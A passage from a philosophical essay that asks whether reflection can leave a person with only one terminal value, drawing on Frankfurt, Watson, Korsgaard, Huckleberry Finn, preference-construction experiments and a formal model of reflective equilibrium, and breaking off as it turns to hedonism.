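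Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) contains the most demanding of the six tests. Korsgaard argues that because people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, the desire alone doesn't give them a reason to act. They have a reason only if they can accept acting on the desire as a principle that fits their idea of who they are. Ruth has tested only one of her drives this way, when she asked whether she should do less for her brother.

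| To value something is to... | Kin | Curiosity | Status | Revenge | Group loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| have a drive towards it | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| have a drive towards it and not disapprove | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| desire to desire it | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| want the desire for it to move one to act | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| judge it good | yes | yes | no | no | no |
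| endorse acting on the desire after asking whether to | yes | not yet | not yet | not yet | no |

More of Ruth's drives count as values on the weaker tests. The last row might seem to support blacktrance, but Ruth has only one value there because she has asked the question only once. If she asked it about her curiosity, she would probably endorse that too. On Korsgaard's test a person starts with no endorsed drives and adds them by reflecting. On Katsafanas's test she starts with nearly all of them, and reflection mostly removes them. (It can add some as well, for example when a man with a puritan upbringing stops disapproving of sexual pleasure.)

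Blacktrance's view that people begin with many apparent values and lose all but one fits Katsafanas's test much better than Korsgaard's. But on Katsafanas's test, Ruth's interest in the history of medicine would stop being a value only if she came to disapprove of it, and it is hard to see why she would. Deciding that her brother matters more would not be enough.

Strict tests also exclude some people who seem to have values. According to *Gary Watson*, a page of study questions from Oxford University Press, some philosophers worry that Watson's account of free agency is too demanding for young children and people with Alzheimer's disease. The same worry applies to his account of valuing. A woman with advanced dementia may be unable to say what makes a life good, but if she still brightens whenever her daughter comes into the room, few people would conclude that she no longer values her daughter.

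### What endorses the endorser?

Ruth wants her ambition to move her, but why should this second-order desire have any authority over the ambition? Watson asks whether a person could be a wanton about her second-order desires. For example, Ruth might also have a faint wish to be less ambitious, and not care which of the two wishes wins. Second-order desires are still desires, so bringing them into a conflict only adds more competing desires. If she appeals to a third-order desire to settle the conflict, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end.

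Frankfurt saw the problem. In a passage that Watson quotes, he answers that a person can end the series of higher-order desires without cutting it off arbitrarily, by identifying herself decisively with one of her first-order desires. Her commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question to ask. Watson thinks this is still arbitrary, because she has only refused to go on. He adds that if commitment is what matters, she could commit herself directly to a course of action, and desires about desires would be unnecessary.

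Scanlon observes that Frankfurt, in his later articles, increasingly asks whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of her higher-order attitudes rather than others. By the early 1990s he explained wholeheartedness as a kind of satisfaction, in which a person has no inclination to change her psychological state. This is a better answer because the absence of an inclination is not a further desire and doesn't itself need endorsement. It is also close to Katsafanas's view, which requires only that a person have no objection. The weakness of both views is that people can be satisfied because they are tired or resigned.

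There may still be good reasons to stop reflecting. In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) says that when people approve or disapprove of their own feelings, they create an inner division that impairs their capacity for "untroubled spontaneity" and exposes them to psychological disorders. A person who never stopped asking whether she endorsed her love for her brother would probably be worse at loving him.

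Watson answers that a person can reject one of her values only from the standpoint of others she still accepts, so she cannot step outside all of them at once. Korsgaard answers that a person can question her identity as a sister or a pharmacist, but eventually reaches her identity as a human being, a creature who needs reasons to act. The person cannot coherently disown this identity while she still looks for reasons.

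The regress need not stop at a single value that supports all the others, because different lines of questioning can end in different places. Watson's account doesn't require a highest value. Ruth can question her honesty in light of her love for her brother, and on another day question how she shows that love in light of her honesty. Watson accepts that a person's standpoint may contain conflicts she can never resolve, although he is inclined to think that someone with a severe enough split has no standpoint at all. On Korsgaard's account, the questioning does stop in one place, with Ruth valuing herself as a creature who acts for reasons, but this leaves room for many ends and doesn't require her to give up either her brother or her books.

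### Huckleberry Finn

Under Katsafanas's test, a drive does not count as a value if the person disapproves of it, but her disapproval may be less wise than the drive. Nietzsche thought that a person's conscience contains whatever the adults he respected or feared regularly demanded of him, without reason, as a child. On this view, a boy who grew up among slaveholders would have a slaveholder's conscience.

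This is roughly what happens in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling by raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. His conscience tells him that he is helping to rob Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when two armed men ask who is on the raft, he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong and concludes that he is too weak to live by his morality, not that the morality is bad. Jonathan Bennett's "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974) discusses the case as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality.

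Huck's sympathy fails several of the tests, though most readers think it is the best thing about him. It fails Watson's because Huck doesn't judge that protecting Jim is good, and Katsafanas's because Katsafanas counts the feeling that something goes against one's conscience as a form of disapproval. Frankfurt's test gives different answers at different points in the story. On the river, Huck seems to wish he had obeyed his conscience. Later he writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, thinks of their friendship, and tears the letter up, although he believes he will go to hell for it. By then he seems to want his friendship with Jim to determine what he does, and Frankfurt's definition doesn't require him to think it right.

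A defender of the tests can say that they show what Huck values, which may differ from what he ought to value. Unsurprisingly, a person can have bad values and good impulses. But on this view, we learn little about which values are worth keeping by counting the ones someone endorses. If reflection left a person with one value, the values that disappeared might have been better than the one that remained.

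One could also reply that Huck has hardly begun to reflect, since he is a boy who has never heard a serious argument against slavery. Lewis held that a thing is a value if people would desire to desire it once they had imagined it as fully and vividly as possible. Huck has not imagined Jim's life that fully, and he might well endorse his sympathy if he did. The reply is plausible for Huck, but it assumes that reflection improves people's consciences, and an educated slaveholder could reflect for years and only become more consistent.

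By contrast, Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck acts well because he responds to the fact that Jim is a person, even though he could not put this into words and would deny that it mattered. For Arpaly, what someone cares about can differ from what he believes he ought to care about. If so, someone who sincerely says that, after reflection, she values only pleasure might be mistaken about herself. She may still keep promises when breaking them would hurt nobody, and feel ashamed when she fails to. But Arpaly needs a way to distinguish Huck's sympathy from the alcoholic's craving, since each of them disowns his motive and acts on it anyway. The obvious difference is that Jim's humanity is a good reason to help him, whereas nothing about alcohol gives the alcoholic a comparable reason to drink. To say this, however, we already need a view about what is worth caring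 about, which endorsement was supposed to help us find.

### Drives nobody has noticed

Nietzsche also thought that people can hardly name even their cruder drives. He suspected, for example, that the scientist who pursues truth whatever the consequences is attracted to asceticism, the ideal of self-denial, without realising it. Katsafanas wants a test on which this scientist can value asceticism, which is one reason he doesn't require approval. A person cannot approve of an attraction he doesn't know he has, but he can easily fail to disapprove of it. Watson would say that the scientist values asceticism only if, in a calm moment, he would put it forward as part of a good life.

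Counting unnoticed drives as values has an awkward result. Suppose a man envies his brother without knowing it, and for years he has followed news of his brother's failures with an interest that he mistakes for concern. Taken literally, Katsafanas's definition implies that he values his brother's failure until a friend points out the envy and he is horrified. It seems more natural to say that he never valued it. We could exclude the envy by counting an unnoticed drive as a value only if the person would not disapprove of it once he noticed it. But the scientist might disapprove of his asceticism too, and the amended definition would then exclude the case that Katsafanas wanted to include.

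A person who lists her values by looking inward may miscount them. Frankfurt allows that someone can have a desire and believe that she doesn't, so a person who reports a single value may have overlooked others. She may also list too many by including things she has only learned to say. Watson describes people who recoil from divorce only because of their upbringing, and who on reflection see no reason to stay married. They may still call divorce wicked and feel guilty about wanting one, but he does not think they value staying married.

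### The commenter's dilemma

We can now apply these tests to the other commenter's challenge to blacktrance. If values are the drives that people endorse on reflection, why would humans have evolved to endorse only one? And if values are something else, why would either commenter care what their values were?

Blacktrance accepted the first description. Evolution did not necessarily determine how many drives people would endorse, but the commenter's question can be asked without mentioning evolution. Most people who think about their love for their children and their love of music endorse both. If only one is to survive reflection, something must make people stop endorsing the other, and calling the process "reflection" does not explain what that would be.

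How much blacktrance has to explain depends on the test for valuing. If valuing only requires not disapproving, blacktrance has to explain why people would come to disapprove of every drive except one. If it requires judging something good, people would have to stop seeing any good in music or knowledge except as a means. Preferring their children's welfare whenever it conflicted with music or knowledge would not be enough, because they could still see good in both, just as the celibate man may still see good in sex. If valuing requires Korsgaard's kind of endorsement, people might have few values because they had reflected little, but further reflection could then give them more.

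The second half of the dilemma is less troublesome than it looks, because a person may care about what is really worth wanting even if she does not want it yet. Huck would have good reason to be glad to learn that he had been wrong about slavery, whatever he had endorsed before. So values could matter to us even if they are not drives we currently endorse. The challenge is more serious for an account on which something could be a person's value even if she would remain indifferent to it after learning everything relevant and thinking it through. Blacktrance comes close to such an account elsewhere in the discussion by using "values" for what people like rather than what they want. Someone might like a life that she would refuse both before and after careful thought, and the commenter could fairly ask why she should care that she would like it.

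### Approval and consistency

None of the tests explains why people endorse the particular drives they do. In 2025 Byrnes suggested that much of the explanation lies in the innate drive for approval. His proposal has two parts:

1. When a person thinks about herself, she tends to picture how she would look to somebody else. So thoughts about herself feel good or bad largely according to whether her friends and idols would admire what she is doing.
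2. She regards a desire as truly her own when the thought of herself acting on it feels good. When that thought feels bad, she regards the desire as an urge that gets in her way.

Byrnes gives the example of a man who likes reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire people who spend time outdoors and think reading is embarrassing, he will probably say that he wanted to go for a walk but couldn't put down his stupid book. Among bookish friends, he will say that he meant to read but was too restless. His two desires might be equally strong in both cases. Byrnes thinks the friends' opinions also affect what the man uses willpower for and what he would change about himself if he could. They can do so even when nobody is watching, because imagining other people's approval is rewarding. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may imagine such approval 10,000 times a day, often without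 noticing.

Byrnes does not claim that approval decides everything. A tired man may tell himself that he is sick of trying to be his best self, go to bed, and endorse doing so. But if approval is the main influence, a person will endorse roughly as many drives as her friends and idols admire. Most people admire several qualities, such as honesty, courage, wit and devotion to one's children, and do not seem to admire them all for the same reason. If her friends admired people who had the nerve to give up every value except pleasure, she might come to endorse only pleasure, but their admiration would not be evidence that pleasure is the only thing worth having. Byrnes also points out that the influence of approval does little to stop people's desires from changing, because friends are often impressed by someone who has changed.

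The proposal fits Huck's story fairly well. Almost everyone he knows would condemn him for helping a slave escape, which would explain why his conscience bothers him. Just before he meets the armed men, Jim calls him the best friend he has ever had, and Huck's resolve to turn Jim in weakens. If Jim's good opinion now matters to Huck, the drive for approval would motivate him both to turn Jim in and to protect him. Sympathy would also explain the scene, so the scene is weak evidence for Byrnes's proposal.

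One of Byrnes's readers suggested a different explanation. The brain assigns appeal to thoughts somewhat haphazardly, so a person's immediate desires often conflict. Her picture of herself and what she wants is under more pressure to be consistent, so as she forms it, she smooths out the conflicts and leaves out short-sighted urges, such as wanting another drink at two in the morning. The desires that remain are the ones she endorses. The reader added that people think about themselves largely in words, which may make social approval especially influential in this picture, but was not sure the explanation was complete.

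If the reader is right, reflection should remove drives that conflict with a person's other aims and her plans. It would probably remove Ruth's grudge, which she wants to keep but never to act on. It would not remove her curiosity, because she can consistently care about both her brother and the history of medicine, provided she can decide what to do when they compete for her evenings. Pressure for consistency alone would not reduce her values to one, since that would also take pressure for simplicity.

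The two explanations predict different changes in someone who joins a new circle of friends. If Byrnes is right, the values she endorses should drift towards what her new friends admire, even where her old values were consistent. If the explanation is consistency instead, her values should change mainly where she finds a conflict between them. New friends also bring new arguments, so the two effects would be hard to separate. Both explanations are speculative, and Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has yet identified the brain cells his account requires.

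If Byrnes is right, Ruth endorses honesty largely because her friends admire it, and once she learns this, she may wonder whether she should go on endorsing it. Katsafanas considers a similar objection from Sebastian Gardner, who argues that a person can't regard a value as merely the effect of her drives and still regard it as justified. Katsafanas replies that whether she can depends on the value. A man who grew up in a wine region can know that he enjoys wine only because he has drunk it so often, and this doesn't undermine his enjoyment. But learning that he accepted Christian practices only because of his upbringing might well undermine them, because he thought they had some better support.

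Katsafanas also argues that attractions produced by drives can survive the discovery of their source, as some optical illusions persist after we have measured the lines. In Proust's novel, Swann knows that Odette's qualities do not justify his love but still sees her as lovable. His continuing attraction doesn't show that he still values what attracts him. In his calmer moments he judges that Odette is not worth what he gives up for her. On Katsafanas's own definition, this disapproval means he does not value her at those moments.

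The reply about wine is therefore the stronger one. If Ruth regards honesty as the man regards wine, learning about the drive for approval gives her no reason to drop honesty. If she thinks honesty needs support beyond her own psychology, she will have to look for that support, and do the same for every other value she thinks needs it. How many values she keeps will then depend on how much support she demands and where she can find it.

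## How reflection can eliminate a value

In the comments under *White Lies*, a commenter who doubted that reflection would leave a person with only one value gave the most detailed account of how it might. The commenter had once used a method of reflection that tended to have that result but had given it up, and guessed that blacktrance still used it. Blacktrance confirmed this and defended the method.

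### Setting two cases against each other

The method starts with two imagined cases that provoke strong feelings. The commenter used two well-known cases from moral philosophy. In the first, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. The commenter felt that the bystander should pull the lever. In the second, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy one and giving them his organs. The commenter felt that the surgeon should not do this.

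The commenter points out that pulling the lever to save five people at the expense of one can't be inconsistent with refusing to kill one patient to save five, because the two answers are to different questions. The commenter's brain produced both answers, so at least one rule gives both, even if nobody could write it down. The inconsistency appears only when the person tries to explain the answers. "Save as many lives as possible" explains pulling the lever and "never kill an innocent person" explains sparing the patient, but nobody can follow both principles in both cases. Sometimes the reasons for one answer are too complicated to put into words, and then the conflict is between a principle and a feeling.

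The commenter would then keep picturing the two cases in turn until one of the feelings began to weaken. The other feeling grew stronger because it had lasted, and so did the principle that went with it.

The commenter had decided to act to save the most lives rather than to keep their own hands clean. In a third case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a fat man off a bridge into its path. The commenter first felt that one should not push him, but slowly their instinct changed to pushing him. This shows how the method could remove a value even under a lenient test, where a person stops valuing something only if she disapproves of her attraction to it. Once she has settled on one principle, a feeling that conflicts with it starts to look like squeamishness, which people do disapprove of.

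### Five faults and blacktrance's replies

The commenter gave up the method because of five faults. One is that people end up with simple principles merely because these are easy to guess. A person has no direct access to the reasons behind her feelings, so she makes up an explanation, and the first one she thinks of is usually short. Both sides agreed that the truth can correct this mistake, and blacktrance called the correction part of learning. But the correction may come too late, because by the time she thinks of a more complicated principle that fits both cases, she may have lost the feeling that would have made her take it seriously.

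Another fault is that a feeling may get its strength from an irrelevant picture. The commenter borrowed an example from the blogger Yvain, about being extremely happy and inactive for ever. This sounds good to someone who imagines Buddhists sitting on lotuses, and bad to someone who imagines addicts with needles in their arms. Both know that lotuses and needles don't matter in themselves, but the picture still determines which principle they accept. Blacktrance answered that the problem disappears once they consider the principle by itself. This would work if principles had force of their own, but in the commenter's account they get all their force from reactions to the cases that suggested them, so a person who removed every picture might have nothing left to compare. It would be better to try many pictures and see which reactions stay the same.

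Ordinary biases also affect the feelings. The commenter mentions scope insensitivity (caring hardly more about two thousand deaths than about two), a preference for the status quo, and a reluctance to go back on earlier commitments. Blacktrance replied that this objection applies to every kind of decision-making, and is a reason to reflect carefully rather than to give up reflection. That is fair, but this method is more exposed to bias than most because it decides between principles by the strength of the feelings, which scope insensitivity distorts.

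Blacktrance thought the fourth fault, the order of the cases, was the most significant, but again only something to be careful about. The commenter met the trolley first, learned that people who pull the lever are called consequentialists because they judge acts by their results, and then read the later cases as one. Someone who began with the transplant might have gone the other way. The commenter is glad to have become a consequentialist, but admits that an earlier self might not have been, since each version judges the others by its own standards. Being careful is difficult here, because nobody can meet the trolley for the first time twice. (Psychologists have tested how much order matters, but their results bear mainly on whether everyone's reflection ends in the same place.)

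The last fault concerns "sacred" values, which people feel they should never trade for ordinary ones. The commenter says that comparing a sacred value with an ordinary one strengthens the sacred one and weakens the ordinary one, and that which values are sacred depends largely on one's peers. How important a value seems also depends on what it is compared with. Artistic expression, for example, will seem less important to someone who compares it with saving lives than to someone who compares it with not giving offence. Blacktrance replied that people should realise that no values are sacred.

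This answer supports the commenter's position more than blacktrance's. If no value is sacred, a person may give up some of any value for enough of another, so choosing to save a life over art doesn't make art worthless. The commenter makes the same point with a deliberately silly example. If we had to choose between making bald people happy and making people with hair happy, the right choice would depend on how many there were of each, but nobody would conclude that only one group's happiness matters.

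When the commenter asked why most people would endorse this way of reflecting, blacktrance said only that it makes sense. So the exchange contains no argument for the step from "this matters more" to "the other doesn't matter". It does include a psychological claim that choosing between two things makes the chosen one seem better and the rejected one worse. Psychologists have tested something close to that.

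### How choosing changes people's valuations

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to imagine that they were about to graduate and looking for a marketing job. The students first rated job features, such as a private office or a long commute, from −5 (highly undesirable) to +5 (highly desirable). They also rated the importance of the office, commute, salary and holidays from 0 to 8. After a five-to-ten-minute unrelated task, they received two job offers. Splendor offered a private office and an 18-minute commute, but little holiday and a salary $600 below the industry average of $40,000. Bonnie's Best offered $40,800 and more holiday, but a cubicle and a 40-minute commute.

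The researchers then tried to tip the balance by telling half the students that Splendor was in a lively part of town and Bonnie's Best in a dull industrial one, and telling the other half the reverse. In the first group, 92% chose Splendor, and in the second, 72% chose Bonnie's Best. The students then rated the original features again. Whichever they had chosen, they now rated its features higher than before and its rival's lower. Importance ratings for the office, commute and holidays also diverged between those who chose Splendor and those who chose Bonnie's Best, but the ratings for salary did not.

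A lively neighbourhood is a good reason to choose a job, but it has no bearing on how pleasant a private office is. The students nevertheless changed their ratings of the office, the commute and the other features to fit their choice. Before the offers, a student's ratings of the features were not consistently related, but afterwards they tended to favour the same job. Cronbach's alpha, which is near 0 when ratings are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly, rose from −0.22 to 0.48. The students were also confident, averaging over 4 on a scale that went up to 5.

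This might have been rationalisation after the fact. In a second experiment, with 80 more students and no information about the neighbourhood, the researchers therefore told the students to put off deciding, because another firm might buy one of the companies and cancel its jobs. The students rated everything while they waited, gave a preliminary leaning, and later made a final choice. Four changed their minds, and the researchers left them out. To measure how strongly each student favoured Splendor, they multiplied desirability by importance and combined the results into a score, with negative numbers favouring Bonnie's Best:

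| | Before the offers | While waiting | After choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Bonnie's Best | −0.11 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
| Chose Splendor | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The experiment gives good evidence of an early shift only for students who chose Bonnie's Best, who had made most of the change before they committed themselves. Among those who chose Splendor, the shift was smaller and became statistically reliable only after the choice.

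Simon and colleagues explain the results by supposing that features and options influence each other. Liking the private office makes Splendor look better, which in turn makes the office look better. The mind settles once all the evaluations favor the same option. This closely resembles the commenter's description, in which the winning feeling and its principle strengthen each other. The researchers had found larger shifts in earlier work on legal cases, and they suggest this was partly because legal arguments are more abstract and ambiguous. Someone thinking about a legal case can come to see either of two precedents as better, whereas a student can't easily come to prefer a lower salary to a higher one. Moral principles are presumably closer to precedents in this respect.

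None of the students reversed a preference, though, and none stopped caring about commutes. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008) describes the shifts as an inflation of preferences people already had. The shifts also mostly faded. When 28 students rated the features again a week after choosing, their desirability ratings were back to about where they had started. In a second experiment, 82 students each made two choices, and three of the four groups of choosers had returned to their starting point within 10 to 15 minutes.

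The importance ratings are more relevant, since a value that reflection eliminates must lose all its importance. Among the 28 students, the average importance of the dimensions that counted against their choice fell from 5.7 to 4.57 out of 8. A week later it had recovered only to 4.75. Over the same week, the average for the dimensions that counted in favour of their choice fell from 5.9 to 5.16, so the gap between the two shrank from about 1.3 points to 0.4.

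These were imaginary jobs with nothing at stake, and the students had no reason to think about them again. Simon and colleagues say that the shifts might last longer when people keep returning to a decision, as they do with moral questions. Someone who goes over the trolley and transplant cases every week for a year might make the change permanent. But the change would then last because of the repetition, which gives no extra reason to think that the favored principle is right. Someone who weighs honesty against kindness and comes to feel that honesty is unimportant would be wise to stop thinking about it for a week and then see whether it still seems that way.

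### A formal model of reflection

The experiments show how a value can lose support for no good reason. A defender of blacktrance could say that proper reflection is different, because a careful person compares whole sets of judgements and principles and keeps the best set. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model of this process, but the model covers only narrow reflective equilibrium.

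The model begins with a fixed list of sentences about some topic and the logical relations between them. At any time, the person has a set of commitments C, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory T, which is a set of sentences she uses as principles. Rejecting a sentence counts as accepting its negation, and she may also have no view. Her theory must be consistent. A score Z measures how good her position is:

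Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness.

Account is how well the theory fits her present commitments. Systematicity is higher when the theory implies more from fewer principles. Faithfulness is how much she has kept of the commitments she started with. Each of the three has a nonnegative weight, and the weights add up to 1.

When she reflects, she holds her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest Z, then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest Z. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. The process always ends, because there are finitely many positions and every change raises Z.

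Beisbart and colleagues try this on seven sentences, which they leave without any content. To make their third case, case C, easier to follow, suppose the sentences are about honesty and kindness and the person reflecting is called Nora:

| | Sentence | Given "never lie" | Given "always do the kind thing" | Nora at the start | Nora at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Never lie | | false | no view | rejects |
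| s2 | Always do the kind thing | false | | no view | accepts |
| s3 | A historian should not fudge a date nobody will check | true | open | accepts | no view |
| s4 | Chris was right not to lie about the play | true | false | accepts | rejects |
| s5 | It is wrong to spread malicious lies | true | true | accepts | accepts |
| s6 | The nurse was right to say that she didn't mind | false | true | accepts | accepts |
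| s7 | People should visit lonely neighbours | open | true | accepts | accepts |

Nora's five starting judgements don't contradict one another. Their only flaw is that no short theory implies them all. She thinks that Chris should have been honest and that the nurse should not have been, and she might well have reasons for treating the two cases differently. In another of the paper's cases, the starting judgements do contradict one another and reflection removes the contradiction, which is the sort of improvement people hope for.

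### From two principles to one

The weights in this case are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The three measures all have the form 1 − x², where x is a penalty:

- For account, x is the total misfit divided by 7. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to the misfit, and each implication on which Nora has no view adds 0.3.
- For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus 1, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies (counting the principles themselves).
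- For faithfulness, x is the number of starting commitments she has dropped or now rejects, divided by 7.

At step 1, Nora looks for a theory. She could turn all five of her judgements into principles. The fit would be nearly perfect, but five principles are a lot for so few sentences, and Z is only 0.818. "Always do the kind thing" does much better by itself, with 0.952, although it contradicts her judgement about Chris and is silent about the historian. Adding the judgement about the historian as a second principle raises Z to 0.970, the best she can do. ("Never lie" together with visiting neighbours scores exactly the same, and the computer chooses between the two at random.)

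At step 2, she brings her commitments into line with this theory by accepting the general principle of kindness, rejecting "never lie", and changing her mind about Chris. Her commitments now match the theory's implications perfectly, so one might expect her to stop.

But at step 3 she looks at her theory again and asks whether she needs the principle about the historian. Faithfulness is the same either way, so only the other two measures matter:

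| | Account | Systematicity |
|---|---|---|
| Kindness and the historian | 1 | 1 − (1/7)² = 48/49 |
| Kindness alone | 1 − (1/7)² = 48/49 | 1 |

Dropping the second principle costs her 1/49 in account and gains her 1/49 in systematicity. The change in Z is therefore

(α_S − α_A)/49 = (0.55 − 0.35)/49 ≈ 0.004.

This is positive, so she drops it. At step 4 she also drops the judgement about the historian, because her theory no longer implies it. That restores the perfect fit, but it is the second starting commitment she has lost. Because the penalty is squared, faithfulness falls from 1 − 1/49 to 1 − 4/49. Z rises by (α_A − 3α_F)/49 = (0.35 − 0.30)/49, or about 0.001. After this, no change improves her position.

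| Step | What Nora does | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adopts two principles | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.970 |
| 2 | changes her mind about Chris | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3 | drops the principle about the historian | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4 | drops the judgement about the historian | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

Nora started with two judgements that honesty supported but kindness did not. She gave up both, although nobody gave her an argument that honesty doesn't matter. She gave up one because it conflicted with a principle she had since adopted, and the other because it needed a principle of its own.

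The second principle survives step 3 if account weighs at least as much as systematicity. (If the two weights are equal, the theories tie, and under the rules Nora keeps her current one.) With faithfulness still at 0.10, account would need a weight of at least 0.45 instead of 0.35. If its weight were above about 0.78, she would adopt all five of her original judgements as principles at step 1 and keep them. The same judgements can therefore leave Nora with one principle, two or five, depending on the weights.

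Step 4 is even more sensitive to the weights. If faithfulness had a weight of 0.12, and systematicity correspondingly less, Nora would still end up with kindness as her only principle, but she would go on thinking that the historian should not fudge the date. Many people are probably in this position, with a favourite theory and a few convictions that it doesn't explain.

The results also depend on how one measures systematicity. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) tests the model and three variants on a wide range of starting points, and finds that the model's behaviour depends too much on the set-up to support general conclusions about performance. According to the report's *Introduction*, nothing in particular justifies squaring the penalties. Without the squares, Nora would choose kindness alone at step 1 and never adopt the second principle,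 though her final position would be the same.

An appendix to the report, *Alternative Systematicity Measures*, describes a more serious problem. Under the original formula, any theory with a single principle gets the maximum systematicity score of 1, however little it implies. "People should visit lonely neighbours" scores the same as "always do the kind thing". The simulations seldom ended with a theory that implied so little, because such theories fit people's commitments badly. But the formula still rewards a theory for having exactly one principle, in addition to any reward for explaining a lot.

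One alternative measure in the appendix counts the sentences a theory implies besides its own principles. Kindness alone implies six sentences, including itself, so it scores five. Kindness and the historian together imply seven, including the two principles, so they also score five. By this measure the two theories are equally systematic, so Nora would gain nothing at step 3 by dropping the second principle. She would keep it however little weight account had.

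According to the appendix, this measure is flawed because it lets people add "ad hoc" principles, which add nothing to a theory except themselves, without penalty. The complaint is reasonable in science, where we expect laws to work together. It is less obviously reasonable in ethics, because if value pluralism is true, we should expect some principles to have no implications outside their own area.

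### Principles are not values

Even if Nora ends up with one principle, she may still have more than one value. "Produce as much happiness and knowledge as possible, counting knowledge double" is one principle that contains two values. The other commenter had similarly suggested that a person could call a combination of several values "goodness" and treat it as one complex value. Conversely, a hedonist may live by a dozen principles about promises, illness and money, but accept them all only for the sake of pleasure.

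The model counts sentences, whatever their content. This seems to make reduction trivial, since we can always join two principles with an "and". Beisbart and colleagues reply in a footnote that the person can only adopt sentences from the list, so she can't adopt the joined sentence unless the list contains it. This keeps the model from being trivial, but whoever writes the list then has a large influence on how many principles survive. Suppose we gave Nora an eighth sentence, "always do the kind thing, and historians should not fudge dates". She could adopt it as her only principle, get the maximum score for systematicity, and keep everything she believed after step 2.

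They also suggest leaving complicated principles off the list. A rule like this is probably necessary, since otherwise any jumble of opinions could count as a single principle. But a pluralist would say that a weighted combination of honesty and kindness is exactly what Nora should be considering, and that excluding it for being complicated decides the question in advance.

The choice of sentences puts honesty at a disadvantage in a second way. "Never lie" and "always do the kind thing" are absolute rules that contradict each other, so Nora's theory can't contain both. Most people who value both honesty and kindness accept neither rule. They think lying is always bad in some respect, but that kindness sometimes justifies it. If the list had contained these weaker principles, Nora could have accepted both without contradiction. She would then have needed a way to weigh them, which the model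 doesn't provide because its commitments have no degrees of strength. Beisbart and colleagues say that degrees would be easy to add.

The paper set out to show that one can state the idea of reflective equilibrium precisely and consistently, so it would be unfair to hold all this against it. Case C shows that reflection can eliminate a principle from a consistent set of judgements when simplicity has enough weight. But it can't support blacktrance's claim that people in equilibrium have only one terminal value.

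### What could justify the weight on simplicity

Beisbart and colleagues leave open what should determine the weights. Perhaps the method itself requires certain weights, perhaps they depend on the topic, or perhaps each person may choose her own. If each person may choose, a monist and a pluralist could start from the same judgements, reflect without error, and still disagree. Blacktrance therefore needs a reason why everyone ought to weight simplicity heavily.

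Scientists usually prefer theories with fewer principles because observations contain errors. A theory with a separate principle for every observation fits the errors along with the facts, so it predicts new observations badly. The commenter's five faults suggest that moral judgements contain plenty of errors too, and Nora may be right to distrust a faint conviction about a historian's date when none of her other beliefs support it. But this is a reason to discard isolated or weak judgements, not a second principle that rests on many firm ones. A physicist wouldn't give up a well-supported law just to have only one.

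The argument also assumes that something simple lies behind the errors. If Nora is trying to discover what she values, we have no particular reason to expect this. Evolution seems to have left people with many drives, and learning gives them more, so a short description of what someone cares about is likely to leave things out. If she is trying to discover moral facts that hold regardless of what she cares about, they might be simple, but that needs its own argument.

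Another reason to favor simplicity is that it helps people escape bad starting points. A person who grew up with prejudices and makes only small repairs to her opinions will end up with more consistent prejudices. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, tested the model on this in 11,250 simulated set-ups, comparing it with cruder procedures that only tidy up a person's initial commitments or drop one at random when they conflict. The model did significantly better with some weights, and those that worked well generally gave a lot to both account and systematicity. This is a good reason to keep the weight on faithfulness low, but it doesn't settle whether systematicity should outweigh account, which is what decided Nora's case at step 3.

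But if faithfulness has no weight at all, then, as the *Introduction* points out, the best positions are all those with a single principle and exactly the commitments that follow from it. Any principle on the list would do equally well, including "never visit lonely neighbours". (Nora might not reach one of these positions, because she would still keep her second principle at step 3 if account weighed at least as much as systematicity.) The score can favour kindness over an absurd principle only if Nora's starting judgements have some weight, but then they may support more than one principle.

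A simple set of values is also easier to live by. It would help Nora make up her mind, explain herself to others and notice when she was making excuses. These advantages might justify following one rule in daily life, but she could follow it for convenience while believing that several things matter. If the only objection to honesty is that it makes decisions harder, then by dropping it Nora would be giving up something she thinks is good to save herself trouble.

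Blacktrance would do better not to rely on a heavy weight for simplicity. When Nora dropped the principle about the historian, she also had to give up her judgement that he should leave the date alone, because kindness didn't imply it. If kindness had implied it, the principle would have been redundant. Even a tiny weight on systematicity would then have been enough to remove the principle, and she would have kept her judgement. So the most promising way to argue for a single value is to show that it explains what seemed good about all the others, as hedonists try to do with pleasure.

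## The case that pleasure is the one value left

Another commenter asked what simple thing people actually value, and blacktrance answered pleasure, because anyone who had enough of it would like it more than anything else. Philosophers have defended hedonism in other ways. John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick appealed to what people desire and approve of when they think carefully. More recent hedonists have argued that pleasure explains why people want everything else, or that evolution discredits our belief in every other value.

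Prudential hedonism is the view that only pleasure and pain make a person's own life go better or worse for her. A prudential hedonist can still value her daughter's life for its own sake, just as people sometimes sacrifice their own interests for a cause. Reducing all values to one requires a stronger form of hedonism, which holds that nothing except pleasure is worth valuing for its own sake.

### The liking test

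Blacktrance's example of enough pleasure was wireheading, which means producing pleasure by stimulating the brain directly. The argument runs as follows:

1. What a person values is whatever she would like most. What she wants matters only as a sign of what she would like.
2. Anyone who had enough pleasure would like it more than anything else.
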